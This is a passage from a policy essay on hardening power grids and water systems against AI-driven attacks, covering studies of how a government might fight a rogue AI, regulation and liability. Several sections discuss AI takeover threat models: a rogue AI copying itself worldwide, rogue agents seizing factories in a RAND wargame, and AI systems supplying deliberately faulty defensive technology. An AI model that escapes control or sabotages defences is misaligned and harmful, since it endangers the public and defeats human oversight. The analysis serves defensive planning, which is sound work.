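### Why not wait and fight back?

A government could save the cost of building to this standard and plan instead to defeat a dangerous AI after it appears. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three ways the United States might try to defeat an AI that has copied itself around the world and is threatening a catastrophe.

The most violent is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, which produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion covers only about 100,000 square kilometres with a strong pulse, so reaching a tenth of the world's land would take

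15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions.

A windowless, metal-sided building cuts the field inside to a tenth, so the AI's data centres might survive while the power grid that people depend on failed. Other nuclear states might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

The second option is to shut down the internet to stop the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies. The United States has the most influence over the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers are headquartered there. If those servers were shut down, most lookups would still work for about a day because many other computers keep copies of the addresses, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting the physical connections would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea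 cables. Vermeer considers a complete disconnection impossible in the time available.

The third option is to release other AI programs that use up the rogue AI's computing power or hunt down its copies. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work than the others, but a program strong enough to win might be hard to control.

He concludes that none of the three is reliable, and that governments should focus on prevention and on planning together before a crisis. He calls his analysis preliminary, and he left out local measures, such as cutting the power to one data centre, which might be enough if someone noticed the AI early. His study is good evidence against relying on a worldwide remedy, but it doesn't show that every remedy would fail.

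It also suggests a less familiar reason to prepare plants for isolation. No government could switch off the internet for a week if doing so also stopped the water and electricity. If plants could run on their own, a shutdown would be less destructive and perhaps feasible.

RAND has also simulated such a crisis in four exercises called Robot Insurgency, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). A total of 50 players advised an imaginary US president. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are taking over factories.

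The players wanted to prepare for war if they blamed China, and to get China's help if they blamed a rogue AI. Hardening critical infrastructure was one of the few steps they considered worth taking in either case. They asked for backup systems, a list of the equipment to disconnect first, and plans for shutting machines down. Some suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines in case the software could no longer be trusted. The players thought the United States had not done the necessary planning.

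These exercises show what officials might find they lack in a crisis. They are poor evidence of how likely the crisis is or whether the backups would be worth the money, because the designers wrote a scenario in which existing defences had already failed. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations.

### From secure software to "armor the sheep"

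People proposed preparing for advanced AI by securing ordinary computers before today's AI systems existed. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017), Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argued that a world safe against artificial general intelligence would already be safe against cyberattack. They expected that even if the first developer contained its AI, others would learn how to build one and release it. That AI would then find the weaknesses in every system it encountered. Only rules enforced by other computers could restrain it, and those rules would be no more secure than the software they ran on.

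The argument implies that security against hackers is necessary for safety from general AI, but not that it is sufficient. An AI could still design a weapon or persuade people to help it in a world that was safe from hackers.

Peterson and colleagues considered new software for the US electricity grid by far the most urgent of their recommendations. They wanted it to use capability-based security, in which a program can use only the files and devices for which it holds an unforgeable permission. Researchers have known the basic technique since the 1960s, and the seL4 microkernel uses it. The obstacle is the trillions of dollars' worth of software already in use. Peterson and colleagues proposed growing secure systems alongside the old ones, much as cities have owners strengthen buildings against earthquakes when they renovate. They also predicted that a major attack would make matters worse,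 because officials in an emergency would spend more on familiar methods that don't work and avoid anything that looked experimental.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has argued more broadly for speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers. He calls this d/acc, short for defensive acceleration. He made the case in his essay "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen.

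In a July 2025 essay, Buterin applied the idea to AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others with one ending in which a superintelligence kills almost everyone by 2030. Kokotajlo reposted the essay with his own objections in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), and other researchers joined the discussion.

Buterin complains that the scenario gives one AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He expects software security to favour the defender in the end, because a developer with a strong AI could find a program's flaws before releasing it. Some flaws would remain where people can't state exactly what they want, or where nobody cares enough to remove them. He thinks neither exception applies to "can an attacker gain root access to the thing keeping us alive?", where root access means complete control of a computer. He therefore wants governments to put more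 effort into protecting potential targets, which he calls "armor the sheep", and less into hunting attackers.

His evidence for the long-run trend is thin, consisting mainly of a graph of falling error rates that an AI research tool compiled. Engineers can also misstate what they want in a system that keeps people alive, as the chlorine example showed. Even if he is right about the long run, the transition could be dangerous. He accepts that an attacker who had the only superintelligent bug finder would find many flaws, and software maintainers already can't keep up with the flaws that AI reports to them. His optimism is more plausible for a new controller than for one that a town installed in 2010.

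### Would a hardened grid matter?

Kokotajlo mainly objects that France could still lose even if it had a grid no superintelligence could hack. In his scenario, the AI also commands a huge army of robots from American and Chinese factories. Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, adds that a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any that people can list in advance. He also notes that the new defensive technology would come from AI systems. If those systems were on the attacker's side, they could supply versions that didn't work.

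Nobody who accepts these premises can rely on hardening to make a hostile superintelligence safe. But Buterin thinks hardening could still help, because a strong chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI from attempting it. Kokotajlo agrees that such measures could prevent a sudden, total AI victory, but not human defeat in the war that followed. Demski's warning about sabotage is also a reason to favour protection that doesn't come from an AI, such as a relief valve, or that people can check with a simple tool, such as a short proof.

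The case for building to this standard depends heavily on how far ahead the most capable AI is. Tom Davidson, who studies the effects of advanced AI, suggests that a defender six months behind might still be safe, because building physical infrastructure takes years anyway. Kokotajlo fears that six months would be too long. Buterin told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that in the worst case one developer makes a sudden leap, finds every further improvement before anyone else and takes over. His strategy works only if several groups have comparable AI.

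Hardening could also distract people from preventing the danger. Kokotajlo compares superintelligence to murder, which society deals with by catching murderers, since giving everyone body armour isn't feasible. He thinks the best strategy is to make sure the most powerful AI systems have good aims. But the two efforts draw on different people and budgets. An engineer who sizes relief valves can't easily switch to AI research, and money a water company saved by not hardening wouldn't go to an AI laboratory. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that hardening also works regardless of who controls the AI.

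Hardening infrastructure and slowing the development of superintelligence compete for politicians' attention, though Buterin favours both. A government that believed its grid was invulnerable might also take more risks with AI, so supporters of hardening have good reason not to oversell it.

### Too unlikely, or too early?

Others object that the worst attack is too improbable to justify much spending. GovAI considers a $100 billion attack on the grid a poor trigger for costly precautions, and Duane Highley, an Arkansas electricity executive, complained to senators about a fascination with catastrophe. They have a point about measures that help only in an extreme case. A small utility would be foolish to give up its market income forever to prevent an attack that could do it little harm.

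But an attacker can defeat today's defences without being superhuman in every way. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that AI agents need to excel in only one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication to be useful. Agents that can cross a protected network in hours already exist, so designers who plan for speed and large numbers are planning for something researchers have measured.

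The incident reports suggest a more practical objection: operators should first spend the money on fixing weak passwords and exposed devices. Most known intruders needed only these weaknesses to get in. Fixing them is also cheap, as French shopkeepers showed after the refrigerator attacks. A town whose pump still has its factory password should change it before buying a data diode.

This settles what to do first with old equipment, but it is less helpful to an engineer designing a new pumping station, where a float switch costs little and doesn't delay basic security work such as changing passwords. Good security habits also have to last through 20 years of staff turnover at every site, and they don't stop a malicious update or a stolen login. A physical limit such as a float switch needs testing and repair, but it doesn't depend on every employee being careful every day.

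Andrew Faulhaber would put coordination first. In CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, he notes that CISA lacks clear authority to direct other agencies in an emergency. He wants the agencies to work side by side in a physical operations centre, and small companies to get free threat information. Coordination would help neighbouring utilities plan their isolation together, but it would do less against an attack that hit hundreds of sites within minutes, before anyone could share a warning.

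### Who pays for a blackout?

A utility bears only a small part of the harm when its customers lose power. In 2024 Texas regulators adopted a figure of $35,000 for the average cost to customers of losing a megawatt-hour of electricity. At a typical household price, the companies that supply it would lose about $150 in sales, or

150 ÷ 35,000 ≈ 0.4 percent

of the customers' loss. They would also have to pay for repairs, but the gap is so large that a company could sensibly refuse to buy protection that would be a bargain for its region.

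Courts don't always make utilities compensate the people harmed by their failures. During New York's 1977 blackout, a 77-year-old tenant named Julius Strauss fell on a dark basement staircase. A jury in another case found the electricity company, Consolidated Edison, grossly negligent. But in 1985 the state's highest court ruled that Strauss couldn't sue the company, because his landlord was its customer for that part of the building. The judges feared that a wider duty would expose the company to claims from millions of people.

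A regulated monopoly can usually recover the cost of an approved investment through its bills and earn a profit on it. It may therefore be eager to build a second network, but it has to persuade the regulator to raise bills because of an attack that may never come. A power station in a competitive market can't count on recovering the cost. If it pays for better protection and its rivals don't, they can undercut it. A rule that binds all of them removes that disadvantage.

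### Guidance and binding rules

CI Fortify, the programme of guidance on isolation, is voluntary in the United States. But Crowell & Moring expects it to affect companies, because after an attack, regulators, insurers and courts may ask why an operator ignored the guidance. That prospect may persuade the board of a large company, but it is a weaker threat to a town that runs its own water works with one part-time operator.

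An attempt to regulate cyber security at American water utilities failed. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check it when they inspected water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and two trade associations joined them, arguing that the agency had exceeded its powers and that small towns would bear the cost. A court suspended the requirement in July, and the agency withdrew it in October, a month before the attack on Aliquippa.

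The North American electricity industry has binding standards, known as Critical Infrastructure Protection. NERC writes them, the federal energy regulator approves them, and a violation can cost a company more than $1 million a day. Some of the minimum practices they set suit a slower attacker. For many systems, a company has up to 35 days to assess a new patch and another 35 to install it or plan some other protection, but an AI agent may need far less time to break in.

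The standards are also generally stricter for large sites, such as a power station that can deliver 1,500 megawatts, than for small ones, such as a station that can deliver 100. This makes sense for breakdowns, but an attacker who stopped 30 of the 100-megawatt stations at once would remove 3,000 megawatts. NERC proposed stronger controls for smaller sites in 2024, partly because of the danger of coordinated attacks.

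The European Union divides the duty between operators and manufacturers. Its NIS2 directive requires operators of essential services to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures, taking into account the latest technology, the cost, and the likelihood and severity of an incident. Under this wording, a regulator could demand protection against AI agents, but a company could argue that it was too expensive.

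From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will bar makers of connected products from selling any with a known exploitable flaw, and will require them to ship products with secure default settings. They will normally have to provide security updates for at least five years, or longer if customers can expect to use the product for longer. This makes manufacturers deal with the factory password, and it helps buyers who can't judge a product's security themselves. But a controller can comply with the Act and still contain flaws that only an attacker's AI has found.

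### The emergency order of August 2026

President Donald Trump took a different approach on 26 August 2026 with the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), which lets the energy secretary block purchases of foreign equipment for the high-voltage grid and large power stations. To block a purchase, the secretary must find that the supplier has ties to a hostile country or other listed entity, and that the purchase creates an undue risk of, for example, sabotage or remote interference.

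The order covers relays, PLCs and safety systems, including equipment already in service. The secretary can order a utility to isolate, disconnect or replace a device, after considering whether this would disrupt the power supply and whether a secure substitute is available. Fox Business' *Trump order could force US utilities to replace foreign power equipment* notes that utilities could face new costs, and the order provides no money to cover them.

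The order is a poor substitute for a design standard, however, because it assesses equipment mainly by who supplied it. It would allow an American-made controller that accepts commands from anyone. It mentions AI only as one reason the country needs more electricity. It also excludes local distribution networks and lines below 69 kilovolts, as Morgan Lewis' *Bulk-Power System Executive Order Adds a New Grid Supply Chain Compliance Layer* (2026) explains. It therefore does nothing for a town's water pump and probably little about rooftop solar panels.

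The Energy Department began consulting utilities and manufacturers in September, according to its *CESER Holds Industry Engagement Webinar Covering Recent Bulk-Power System Executive Order* (2026). It has until 24 December to publish any rules it needs. Trump issued a similar order in May 2020, and Joe Biden suspended it on his first day as president. A utility that buys equipment to use for 20 years can't count on an order lasting that long.

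### What attacker do the rules assume?

A rule can list tasks for a company to perform, or it can describe an attacker that the company's equipment has to withstand. The table compares the main examples.

| Rule or guidance | Is it binding? | What it assumes about the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| CI Fortify | No | The attacker already has some access to the control network |
| North American grid standards | Yes | Mostly lists tasks, without defining an attacker |
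| NIS2 | Yes | Leaves each operator to assess its own risks |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, for manufacturers | Leaves each manufacturer to assess its product's risks |
| August 2026 order | Yes | A hostile country works through its suppliers |
| IEC 62443 | Only if a law or contract requires it | At the top level, a skilled and motivated attacker with extensive resources |
| US nuclear security rules | Yes | A defined group of attackers, with some details secret |

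None of these published assumptions requires equipment to withstand attacks at the speed of an AI. IEC 62443, an international family of standards for industrial control systems, comes fairly close. It defines four security levels by the attacker's means, resources, skills and motivation, but it doesn't specify how quickly the attacker works or how many sites it attacks at once. A utility could specify both in a purchase contract.

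Nuclear power has the most developed version of the idea. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines a "design basis threat", the attack a plant's owner must be able to defeat. It includes well-trained armed intruders, help from an employee, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The commission keeps the details secret and stages mock armed assaults to test the guards.

Owners of American nuclear plants don't have to prepare for every kind of attack. In the 1960s, opponents of new reactors at Turkey Point in Florida argued that the plant should be able to survive an attack from Cuba. The government decided in 1967 that owners did not have to design plants to withstand attacks by enemies of the United States, because defending the country was the government's job. After the attacks of September 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also declined to make owners defend their plants against hijacked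 airliners. But in 2009 it required designers of new reactors to assess the effects of a large aircraft crash and to limit the damage where practical.

The 1967 rule, which exempts owners from defending against attacks by states, would be a bad model for the grid. An army can try to intercept a bomber before it reaches a reactor, but a hostile state can send a command straight to a privately owned pump. The exemption would also cover many of the attackers most likely to have the best AI. The aircraft rule is a better guide because it leaves the government to stop the attacker and requires the designer to limit the harm if the government fails. The government could also pay for protection that benefits the country more than the utility.

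A design basis for the grid could require that equipment survive the worst sequence of commands its operator could send, at any speed and at many sites at once. Enforcing this kind of standard across critical infrastructure would be difficult because there are so many facilities. The nuclear regulator stages mock assaults about every three years at each of some 50 sites, while the United States has around 50,000 community water systems.
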